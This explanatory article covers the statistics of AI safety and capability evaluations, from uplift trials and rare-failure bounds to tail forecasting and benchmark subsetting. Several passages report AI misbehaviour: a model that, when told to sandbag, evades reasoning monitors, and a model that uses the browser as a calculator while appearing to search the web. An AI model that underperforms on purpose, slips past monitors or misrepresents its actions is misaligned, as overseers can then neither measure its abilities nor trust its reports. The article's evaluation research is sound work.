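A threshold of 50 percent is ambiguous unless it specifies how many attempts the model gets. ExploitBench gives full credit for a flaw if the model runs its own code on the target in any of five attempts. A model that succeeds in 30 percent of attempts would get that credit 83 percent of the time. When Irregular, a security company, tested Astra for OpenAI on ten long hacking scenarios, Astra solved nine at least once, but its average success rate was 59 percent.

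The right figure depends on the attacker. One who can retry in private needs only one success, while one who would be caught after a failure must succeed on the first attempt. With either figure, the ten scenarios count as only ten items.

### Why a low score may understate ability

OpenAI describes its evaluation results as a lower bound on what the model can do. Better prompts, longer runs, further training or different scaffolds might bring out abilities that the tests missed. Trying to bring out these abilities is called *elicitation*. A confidence interval doesn't measure how good the elicitation was, because it covers only the model's performance under the test conditions.

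Refusals are the easiest case to measure. Astra answered 38 of the 60 tacit-knowledge questions correctly and refused 16. Its score is 63 percent if refusals count as failures, 86 percent if the evaluator leaves them out, and 90 percent if they count as successes. With a threshold of 80 percent, the first score would rule out a crossing at the 5 percent significance level, and the last would demonstrate one. For several of its tests at the Critical level, OpenAI avoided this problem by using a version of the model trained to be helpful without refusing.

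Weak tools are harder to correct for. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of its seven hardest challenges, which is still consistent with a true success rate of up to 35 percent. OpenAI's experts ran the model with web access and up to 64 helper agents, and it broke into both of their hardened targets. The targets also differed, so elicitation may not explain the whole difference, but anyone who saw only the first result could have reached the wrong conclusion. In its framework, Google DeepMind calls for conservative evaluations because outsiders may put far more effort into elicitation than the developer does.

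A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag, it could avoid detection by the systems that monitor its reasoning. This is not evidence that Astra held back in the threshold tests, but it weakens any argument that monitoring would have caught sandbagging there.

A score can also overstate a model's capability because of chance or leaked answers. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then successfully exploited a different flaw it recalled from memory. A high score is good evidence that a model has crossed the threshold only after someone has checked how the model got it.

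### Time horizons

METR summarises a model's ability as a *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes with 50 percent probability. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A threshold can then be a duration, such as one working week.

To estimate the horizon, METR gives the model software tasks that take people from seconds to many hours. It then fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as tasks get longer:

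probability of success = 1/(1 + e^(−b(log₂h − log₂t)))

Here t is the human time for a task, b sets how steeply success falls, and h is the time horizon, the value of t at which the probability of success is one half. METR computes the confidence interval with a bootstrap that accounts for how the tasks are related. It resamples families of similar tasks, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and refits the curve each time. The middle 95 percent of the resulting horizons form the interval.

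The curve can be estimated precisely only if the model passes some tasks and fails others on both sides of the horizon. Suppose that task lengths double from one minute up to 17 hours, with 20 independent tasks at each length, and that the model's odds of success fall by 45 percent with each doubling. The usual large-sample approximation then gives these intervals.

| True horizon | Position among the tasks | Approximate 95% interval |
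|---|---|---|
| 32 minutes | In the middle | 21 to 48 minutes |
| 17 hours | At the longest tasks | 8 to 36 hours |
| 68 hours | Four times the longest task | 13 to 350 hours |

Every row has 220 tasks, but the interval widens because a strong model passes nearly everything, so the few long tasks it fails determine the whole estimate. In February 2026, METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 6 to 98 hours, and warned that the model had nearly saturated its tasks. If the threshold had been a 40-hour week, that estimate could not have shown whether the model was above or below it. METR needed more long tasks, which are the most expensive kind to build, because more attempts at the short ones would not have helped.

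OpenAI applied the same idea to mathematics competition problems that Astra had to solve without writing out its reasoning, and also used a bootstrap for the interval.

### Trials with human participants

Many thresholds concern what a person can do with a model's help. An *uplift trial* measures this by giving some participants the model and others only ordinary tools such as web search. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists a trial on acquiring biological weapons among Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), Google DeepMind says it uses studies with human participants to test how well models can manipulate people.

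The participants are the sample in such a trial. Twenty people who each attempt ten tasks produce 200 results, but a skilled person tends to do well on all ten, so each person's results are correlated, like answers to questions about the same passage.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that most existing trials are too small. In a safety trial, a missed danger is worse than a false alarm, although behavioural scientists usually guard most carefully against false positives. The paper therefore proposes 95 percent power, with a 5 percent false-positive rate, to detect the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern. For the same reason, it recommends only lenient corrections for multiple comparisons, with uncorrected results reported alongside.

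They measure uplift as the performance of people with the model divided by that of people without it, and give a fivefold increase as an example of a worrying effect. The number of participants needed to detect an increase of that size depends heavily on the share of people who succeed without the model.

| Success without the model | Success with the model | Participants per group, 80% power | Participants per group, 95% power |
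|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 20 | 32 |
| 2% | 10% | 138 | 227 |
| 1% | 5% | 285 | 470 |

Raising the power from 80 to 95 percent takes about 65 percent more people. A harder task, on which few people succeed unaided, can take more than ten times as many. The most dangerous tasks are probably this hard, and recruiting 940 people with suitable training for a laboratory trial is rarely practical. Researchers can reduce the number by scoring partial progress, but they then have to decide how much each step matters.

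The ratio is also unreliable in small trials. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio, where nobody succeeds unaided, as a flag for a new and dangerous ability. Suppose each group has ten people and everyone has a 10 percent chance of success, with or without the model. There is a 23 percent chance that nobody in the unaided group succeeds and somebody in the aided group does, which would flag a model that doesn't help.

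A trial that finds no significant uplift has not shown that uplift is small. To show that, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an *equivalence test*. The evaluator chooses the largest acceptable effect in either direction, and the null hypothesis is that the true effect is at least that large. Two one-sided tests, one for each direction, have to reject it. If the largest acceptable effect is 10 points and a trial finds an uplift of 5 points with a standard error of 6, the uplift is not significant. But the equivalence test also fails to reject its null hypothesis, because the data are compatible with an uplift of almost 15 points. For a safety threshold, only the upper limit really matters, so a single one-sided test against it is enough.

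Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend a third condition in which the model works alone, to show whether the participants contributed anything. Because a trial can take months, they suggest predicting the uplift of new models from benchmark scores, using a regression fitted to earlier trials. Each trial would supply only one data point, so it would be a long time before such predictions could support a decision near a threshold.

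### Statistical tests and expert judgement

Hundreds of items may be unnecessary if a few well-chosen tasks can settle the question. The Astra case supports this view, because a model that breaks into a hardened browser without guidance has shown that it can, and no confidence interval is needed. Experts can also see how a model succeeded, whereas a lucky guess and an original attack count equally toward a pass rate. The 266-item calculation assumes that the items are a random sample of the dangerous tasks, but nobody can draw such a sample because there is no list of those tasks.

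These arguments work well for showing that a model has crossed the threshold, but much less well for showing that it hasn't, because we would expect a model just above the threshold to fail two or three very hard tasks, as would one far below it. Even a success settles only part of the question. OpenAI's Critical level requires attacks on "many" hardened systems, and generalizing from two targets to many took judgement.

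To show that a model has not crossed the threshold, evaluators do better with a larger number of tasks that any dangerous model would have to be able to do, such as troubleshooting a failed experiment. If the model is far below the threshold on those tasks, 63 independent items can be enough. Gekker and colleagues argue that a single excellent evaluation rarely supports a conclusion, and that a large number of poor ones usually doesn't either. They recommend overlapping tests, so that one lucky or unlucky result does not determine the conclusion, and tests both at the threshold and just below it.

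Expert judgement also has error rates, and none of these frameworks gives them. The experts often work for the company that is waiting to release the model. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis of the latest version, criticizes the framework for still depending on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Anthropic requires a full outside review of its risk reports only when a model has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report omits important information. Anthropic itself decides whether the model has crossed that threshold.

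Statistics can't determine which tasks to use or what level is dangerous, but writing the test plan in advance limits how much evaluators can adjust their judgement once they know the score. Gekker and colleagues want experts to argue about a threshold while they design the evaluation, so that they can agree afterwards on whether a model has exceeded it. That discussion should also cover the null hypothesis, the pass rule, the treatment of refusals and the safety margin. On Astra's 60 tacit-knowledge questions, changing only the treatment of refusals was enough to reverse the verdict.

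## How many queries can rule out a rare failure

A few hundred queries can be enough to tell whether a model scores above or below a 50 percent threshold, but they are far too few to rule out a failure that happens once in 10,000 queries. No number of queries can show that a model never fails. However, after n independent queries without a failure, an evaluator can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

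If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n queries without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The evaluator rejects every value of p that makes this chance smaller than 5 percent. The largest value that remains is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for large n this is close to 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended that surgeons use it when they read of a complication rate of zero in a sample of more than 30 patients. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require it when a trial has not produced a particular side effect.

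Zero failures in 520 queries is consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.57 percent, or 1 in 174. With zero in 2,100, the upper limit falls to 0.14 percent, or about 1 in 700. For n queries, the limit rises to about 4.7/n with one failure and about 6.3/n with two. If the developer fixes the failure, the evaluator can't treat the old run as having zero failures, because the fixed model is a different model and needs new queries.

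### Planning a clean run

An evaluator who accepts a model only if it produces no failures in n queries can choose n so that an unsafe model rarely passes. To keep the probability of accepting a model with failure rate p at or below φ, n must be at least ln φ/ln(1 − p).

| True failure rate | Queries for false certification below 5% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
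| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |

A test that allows no failures limits the risk of certifying an unsafe model, but it can also reject safe ones. Suppose the highest acceptable failure rate is 1 in 1,000 and the evaluator makes 2,995 queries. A model with a rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times safer than required, still has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once and being rejected. To have a 95 percent chance of passing, a model needs a failure rate of about 1 in 58,000. A longer test that allows a few failures rejects fewer safe models. With 6,300 queries and up to two failures allowed, a model with a rate of 1 in 1,000 still has a 5 percent chance of passing, while the model with a rate of 1 in 10,000 passes 97 percent of the time.

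A small failure rate can still mean many failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the estimated failure rate by the expected number of queries. After 2,100 clean queries, a service that handles a million queries a day could still produce about 1,400 failures a day.

That figure is an upper limit and makes a poor forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that conservative 95 percent bounds can backfire when people use them in later calculations. One alternative is a Bayesian average, but after a run with no failures it depends heavily on the prior. A prior that treats all failure rates as equally plausible gives an average forecast of 476 failures a day. Another standard prior, which gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1, gives half that, 238. The paper recommends building real knowledge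 into the prior instead, which is good advice if earlier models provide any.

### How far a clean run should shift a belief

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how strongly a clean run favours a safer model over a less safe one. (Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave.) Let p_u be an unacceptable failure rate and p_s an acceptable one, which Kaur usually sets at half of p_u. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the result at the unacceptable rate, divided by its probability at the acceptable rate. For a clean run it is:

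((1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s))^n

Multiplying the prior odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio gives the new odds. For 520 clean queries and failure rates of 0.1 and 0.05 percent, the ratio is 0.77. Someone who began with even odds would still put the probability of the unacceptable rate at 44 percent.

| Unacceptable rate (acceptable rate is half) | Clean queries to shift the odds 2-fold | 10-fold | 100-fold |
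|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

If a model fails on 1 percent of queries, a run of 299 queries has a 5 percent chance of showing no failures. At a failure rate of 0.5 percent, that chance is 22 percent. A clean run therefore shifts the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of about 4.5, not the 20 that the 5 percent figure might suggest.

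If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, and the odds that the model is safe start even, the evaluator needs to shift those odds 100-fold. That takes 915 queries without a failure if the failure rate is 1 in 100, which is easy, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000. Kaur treats 100,000 prompts as the feasible maximum. That many prompts cannot produce even a two-fold shift for failure rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, and Kaur argues that developers should then rely on other kinds of evidence instead of larger benchmarks.

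Kaur also compares a clean run with a run that contains exactly one failure. The likelihood ratio for one failure is:

(p_u/p_s) × ((1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s))^(n−1)

With 520 queries, a clean run and a single failure are equally informative when the unacceptable rate is 0.133 percent. The failure is more informative than the clean run at lower rates and less informative at higher ones. The rate at which they are equally informative is inversely proportional to the number of queries, so with 100,000 queries it is about 0.0007 percent.

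When the unacceptable failure rate is 1 percent, Kaur finds that a run of 520 queries with no failures gives 1.4 times as much evidence for the safer rate as a run with one failure. Even the run with one failure supports the safer rate, because a model that fails 1 percent of the time would fail about five times in 520 queries. One failure counts as evidence against the safer rate only when the unacceptable rate is below 0.267 percent.

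One failure can also show that the model is able to produce a certain harmful output, provided that an evaluator can reproduce the output and the grading is reliable. A run without failures, whatever its length, cannot settle whether the model has that ability.

The same formula applies when a skilled tester adapts each attempt to the model's earlier answers, but the whole campaign counts as one trial because the attempts depend on one another. In Kaur's invented example, a campaign succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. One failed campaign provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at a rate of 1 in 1,000. If the campaign succeeded equally often against both kinds of model, a failed campaign would provide no evidence of safety. A high attack success rate alone therefore does not make a clean result meaningful. The evaluator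 also has to try the same procedure on a model known to be unsafe and, if possible, on an acceptable one.

### The size of existing safety suites

Kaur applied these calculations to eight widely used safety suites, four of which are in the table. The third column gives the power of a one-sided test at the 5 percent level to detect the difference between a model with a 0.5 percent harm rate and one with a 1 percent harm rate.

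| Suite | Prompts | Power to detect a halving from 1% | Chance of a clean run at a true rate of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% | 77.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% | 67.0% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% | 59.4% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 59.3% | 12.2% |

A test needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have 80 percent power to detect that a new version has halved a 1 percent harm rate, or 4,670 if the test is two-sided. Ruling out a 1 percent harm rate takes only 299, and seven of the eight suites are at least that large. A suite that is large enough to rule out a 1 percent harm rate can therefore be much too small to detect a halving.

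The figure of 3,679 applies when the two models' failures are unrelated. If the safer model failed only on prompts where the other model also failed, a paired exact test would need about 1,340 prompts. Evaluators seldom know the overlap in advance, so planning with the larger number is safer.

Kaur's audit takes only the number of prompts from each suite, and its harm rates are assumptions based on sparse published estimates. The suites also measure different things. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless and test whether a model refuses too much, while SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. Kaur acknowledges these limits and calls the mathematics elementary. The audit's contribution is to work out before a test what a clean result could establish. That would improve on current reporting. In nine public developer documents, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers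 of harmful results and trials.

### Independent trials and reliable graders

The rule of three assumes that the queries are independent, so the design effect applies to groups of related prompts, and usually more strongly to repeated answers to one prompt. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) sampled three answers per prompt from several models. The least safe model failed on about 32 percent of answers, yet roughly two-thirds of prompts had three clean answers. Only about 32 percent of prompts would have had three clean answers if failure had been equally likely on every prompt. A thousand answers to ten prompts could therefore all be clean because the ten happened to be easy.

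Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which Kaur discusses, shows why it matters whether an evaluation counts prompts or answers. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a response worse than a standard refusal. The 95 percent interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33 to 3.09 percent. Users receive individual answers, though, and the card doesn't give enough information to calculate the share of bad answers among the 1,640.

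Asking each prompt only once can miss harmful answers that a model gives rarely. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five open models. Llama-3.1-8B's single most probable answer was harmful for 1.6 percent of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

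Some of that increase may come from grading errors. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63 percent of requests even if every answer were harmless. Graders can also miss failures, which lowers the measured failure rate. If the grader catches only 80 percent of failures, a run with no flagged answers gives an upper limit of 3.75/n instead of 3/n.

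### From test prompts to deployment

A test with no failures puts an upper bound on the failure rate only for the kind of prompts the evaluator used. Kaur gives an extreme case in which a model fails on just one kind of prompt, which is almost absent from the test but makes up nearly all the prompts the model receives after release. The test will probably show no failures, but the released model will fail nearly every time. Testing more prompts from the same source would hardly help.

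To apply the bound to deployment, the evaluator needs an assumption that links the two populations. For example, the evaluator could assume that no prompt is more than c times as common in deployment as in the test. The failure rate in deployment is then at most c times the rate in the test. With 2,995 clean queries and a c of 10, the bound is 1 in 100 for deployment, compared with 1 in 1,000 for the test. If the test omits some kind of prompt that occurs in deployment, no finite c exists and this method gives no bound.

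Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user prompts. The benchmark prompts scored 0.19 with one another on a measure of similarity in meaning, but only 0.055 with the real prompts. The real prompts came mostly from ordinary use, so the low score doesn't show that the benchmarks differ from real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to test this.

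Developers can make their tests more like deployment by using their own records of past conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the last answer from each and has the new model write a replacement. A grader then counts the failures, and OpenAI repeats the count on real traffic after release.

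The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for how often it used the browser tool as a calculator while appearing to search the web. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. The largest errors occurred mainly because the simulated tools and settings differed from the real ones. Without that difference, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Chance error in the sample was evidently a smaller problem than unrealistic test conditions.

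Outsiders can try the same method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. For three GPT-5-series models, the average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with OpenAI's recent data. Even if the test matched deployment perfectly, evaluators would still need a large sample. Williams and colleagues point out that a million simulated conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. The chance of missing it is about 90 percent.

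### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures before they happen. They estimate the probability that each prompt will produce a failure, which they call its *elicitation probability*, instead of recording only whether it did. These probabilities can vary greatly across a thousand prompts even when none of them produced a failure.

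The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher.
4. Extend the line to the rarer prompts that a larger deployment would contain.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the largest values follow one of a few standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, which gives a straight line.

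Suppose the prompt at the top 1 percent has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing a failure, and the prompt at the top 0.1 percent has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Between the two, −log p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the trend follows a straight line, −log p falls by a third of its current value with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The worst of 10,000 prompts would then have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 a chance of about 1 in 60.

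In the main tests, a separate model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, each prompt seeking information about how to make the substance. For four Anthropic models, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

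| Forecast | Typical error, extreme-value method | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of prompts above a set probability (1,000 test prompts) | 6-fold | 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one failure (1,000 test prompts) | 20-fold | 300-fold |

The forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time, and too low 34 percent of the time. These are large errors, but a run with no failures would not, on its own, give any forecast for the worst prompt. The method did better at predicting whether a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different instructions. On those questions, the forecast of the highest probability was off by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

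For most of these tests, Jones and colleagues read the probability of one specific output directly from the model. An evaluator who sees only the answers has to send each prompt many times to estimate that probability. In a smaller test that used repeated sampling, they sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt, so a forecast from 1,000 prompts would take at least 100,000 queries. The method reduces the number of different prompts an evaluator needs but may not reduce the number of queries.

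Jones and colleagues also assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Meeting this assumption may not be enough for an accurate forecast. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on real user prompts from WildChat labeled "toxic", using the probability that the answer began with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models.

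The forecast's error has three sources. The first is chance, which with ten scores tends to make the forecast slightly too high. The second is fitting a line to what is really a curve, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The third is a rare, risky kind of prompt that occurs in deployment but not in the test, which makes the forecast too low. A random test of 1,000 prompts has a 74 percent chance of missing a kind that makes up 0.03 percent of deployment, and that kind may be undetectable from the other prompts' scores.

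An evaluator might check for a curve by estimating the shape of the tail, meaning how quickly extreme scores become rarer. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) warns that such estimates can produce false positives. It proposes checks, fixed in advance, of how well the curve fits and whether the answer changes when the tail starts at a different score.

Schwarzer and Niekum's own remedy is to train the model to reduce the forecast's error. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test and a large simulated deployment. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error about 60-fold on new passwords and made leaks much rarer. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version cut the squared error about threefold. The models had at most 8 billion parameters. Only someone who can train the model can use the method.

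### Sampling where failures are likely

Measuring a rare failure rate takes far more queries than ruling one out. To estimate a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate, an evaluator needs about 10 million random queries, according to *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026). The paper reduces this number with *importance sampling*. The evaluator uses more of the prompts that are likely to cause failures, then gives failures on those prompts less weight to correct for this. If a kind of prompt is 50 times as common in the sample as in the original population, each failure on it counts as one-fiftieth.

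Kim and colleagues tested the idea on school maths problems with interchangeable names and numbers. Failures were highly concentrated. In one problem, 82 percent of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. Their method learns such patterns from early failures, and in the best case it needed 156 times fewer queries than random sampling for the same precision. But it can't learn until it finds a failure, and Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem that produced too few failures. The savings therefore apply to failures that are rare but findable, and are little evidence of how the method would perform on a model that has yet to fail.

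Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to the answers instead of the prompts. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the copy, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the copy. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000 for a single request. The method requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it to test a closed model. Each estimate also applies only to one exact wording of a request, and innocent rewording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

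Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only the model's answers and a way to score how severe each one is. They start with random prompts, keep those with the most severe answers, and generate similar prompts whose answers are at least as severe. Repeating this breaks one small probability into a product of several larger ones. If a tenth of the prompts pass each of three stages, the final behaviour has a probability of 1 in 1,000. With as few as 200 queries, they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced extremely long answers.

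The drawback is that the prompts are artificial strings of words, generated from random numbers using another model's vocabulary. The resulting probabilities can be used to compare models on the same strings, but Eshra and colleagues caution that they are not estimates of how often the behaviour will occur in real use.

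## Choosing a smaller subset from earlier models' results

Many benchmarks have public item-by-item results for hundreds of earlier models. These results show which items are hard, which ones strong models tend to get right, and which ones nearly duplicate each other. A random subset ignores all of this. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, use the name "benchmark prediction" for methods that exploit it. The usual procedure has four steps:

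1. Collect the source models' results on every item.
2. Use those results to choose a small subset of items.
3. Run the new model on the subset.
4. Predict the new model's score on the full benchmark.

The goal here is to estimate a model's accuracy on the full benchmark, not on the wider population of questions. Careful selection does little to improve model rankings once a subset has about 250 items, but here the subset is used to estimate a score.

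### Anchor Points

Anchor Points groups items into clusters so that a source model that does well on one item in a cluster tends to do well on the others. The new model answers only the item at the centre of each cluster, called the anchor. Its predicted score is the average of the anchor results, weighted by cluster size. For example, if 1,000 items fall into clusters of 500, 300 and 200, and the new model gets the anchors of the largest and smallest clusters right but misses the other, its predicted score is 70 percent.

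The original method measures similarity between items by the source models' confidence in the correct answer, which suits multiple-choice questions. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to other tasks by clustering items by which source models answered them correctly.

Clusters can be spurious when there are few source models. Five models can produce only 32 patterns of right and wrong answers, so a benchmark of 1,000 items must contain many items that look identical but have little in common. The patterns may also not hold for a new model. Clustering on right and wrong answers became noticeably less accurate when Maia Polo and colleagues tested 40 models specialised for fields such as code, biology or finance.

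### Item response theory and tinyBenchmarks

*Item response theory* comes from educational testing, where examiners use it for exams such as the SAT. It assumes that each test-taker has an ability and that each item has fixed properties. In the two-parameter version, the probability of a correct answer is:

1/(1 + e^(−(αθ − β)))

Here θ is the model's ability, a higher β makes an item harder, and α sets how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. If an item has α = 2 and β = 2, a model of ability 1 has a 50 percent chance of answering it correctly. The chance is 12 percent at ability 0 and 88 percent at ability 2. If α and β are both 0.5, the chances at abilities 0 and 2 are 38 and 62 percent, so a right answer is much weaker evidence of the model's ability.

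One number is a crude description of ability, since a model can be good at law and bad at algebra. tinyBenchmarks therefore makes θ and α lists of up to 15 numbers, and αθ becomes the sum of their products. The method then works as follows:

1. Estimate α and β for every item from the source models' results.
2. Cluster the items by these values, and pick the item nearest each centre.
3. Run the new model on the chosen items, and find the θ that makes its results most probable.
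4. Use θ to predict the chance of success on every other item, and combine these predictions with the observed results.
5. Average this prediction with the cluster-weighted score from the chosen items.

The last step guards against a poor fit of the item-response formula. With n chosen items, the cluster-weighted score gets a weight of b²/(b² + σ²/4n), where b is the typical error of the item-response predictions on held-out source models and σ² is the variance of results between items. For b = 2 percentage points, σ² = 0.2 and 100 items, the weight is 44 percent. The weight grows with the number of items because more items make the observed results more reliable but don't reduce the error of a badly fitting formula.

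Maia Polo and colleagues used about 300 of the 395 models for which they had MMLU results as source models. With 100 of the benchmark's 14,000 items, they predicted the remaining models' scores with an average error of about 2 points. The error exceeded 4 points for only one of 99 models, a very weak one. The method also did well when tested on the most recent models.

This is a 140-fold reduction from the full benchmark, but random sampling would achieve much of it. The average error of a random sample is about 0.8 standard errors, so for a model with an accuracy between 50 and 70 percent, 330 to 400 random items would also give an average error of 2 points. The method uses roughly 70 to 75 percent fewer queries than random sampling.

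Maia Polo and colleagues expect larger estimation errors for a model that fails easy questions and answers hard ones, or after a rapid rise in capabilities. They recommend updating the chosen questions and their parameters with results from newer models.

### Minimum-redundancy selection with ridge regression

Predicting one quantity from a few of many available measurements is an old problem in statistics. Selecting items and predicting a score from them is an example of this problem, and Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) apply two standard tools to it in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*.

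To select items, they use *minimum redundancy maximum relevance*, or mRMR. It relies on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. An item is relevant if a source model's result on it reveals a lot about the model's total score. It is redundant if the items already chosen reveal the same thing. The method starts with the most relevant item and then keeps adding the one with the highest value of:

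(information about the total score)/(average information shared with the items already chosen)

An item that every source model gets right carries no information, so the method mostly picks items of medium difficulty.

They predict the score with *ridge regression*. If x₁ to xₙ are the new model's results on the chosen items, the prediction is w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. The weights minimise the squared prediction errors on the source models plus a penalty proportional to w₁² + … + wₙ². Without the penalty, 30 source models could not determine the weights for several hundred items, because infinitely many sets of weights would fit perfectly. Kernel ridge regression, a variant, also uses pairs of items, since getting both right may be more informative than the two separate results added together.

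Bowyer and colleagues tested the combination on seven benchmarks from a public leaderboard, with 30 source models and a tenth of the items. When the source models covered the whole range of scores, the average error was 1.5 points, compared with 1.9 for tinyBenchmarks and 2.8 for the plain average of random items. When no source model came from the tested model's family, the error was still 1.5 points, and the error for random items was 2.7.

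The method did worse on models stronger than the source models. When the source models came from the bottom half of the leaderboard and the tested models from the top 30 percent, the error rose to 10.5 points, compared with 3.1 for random items. Kendall's τ fell from 0.84 to 0.51, so the method also ranked the strong models badly. Bowyer and colleagues advise against using their subsets for models much better or worse than the source models. They intend the subsets for tasks such as testing every saved version of a model during training, where the next model usually performs similarly to the previous ones.

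### Random items with regression

Zhang and colleagues tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results for at least 84 models. Every method could use 50 items per new model. In the first experiment, a random three-quarters of the models served as source models and the rest as new ones. In the second, the source models were the weakest half and the new models the strongest 30 percent.

| Method | Average error, similar models, 50 items | Stronger models, 50 items | Stronger models, 200 items |
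|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, plain average | 4.8 points | 4.6 points | 2.0 points |
| Random items, ridge regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, ridge regression | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Anchor Points | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Random items, corrected predictions | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

For similar models, ridge regression on randomly chosen items cut the error by 37 percent on average. Trying 10,000 random subsets and keeping the best increased the reduction only to 42 percent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the reduction comes from the prediction step and little from the choice of items.

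For stronger models, the same regression had nearly three times the error of a plain average. Suppose the source models average 40 percent. Their subset scores differ partly by chance, so a regression might learn that a ten-point lead on the subset predicts only a six-point lead on the full benchmark. A new model that scores 45 percent on the subset then gets a sensible prediction of 43 percent, but one that scores 80 percent gets 64 percent, which is too low. Running more items barely helps, because the error comes from the learned rule rather than the sample.

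Bowyer and colleagues likewise found that their predictions tended to be too low for the best models. In a threshold test, such underestimates could lead to false certification. New frontier models are also the most likely to be stronger than every source model.

tinyBenchmarks avoided the worst of these errors, but for stronger models it was no better than a plain average. Its good results on recent models don't contradict this, because a model can be newer than the source models without being much stronger.

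Zhang and colleagues also measured how often a new model succeeded and failed on the same items as the source models, beyond the agreement their accuracies would produce by chance. On almost every benchmark, the prediction methods had larger errors for models with less of this agreement. The plain average's errors showed no such pattern.

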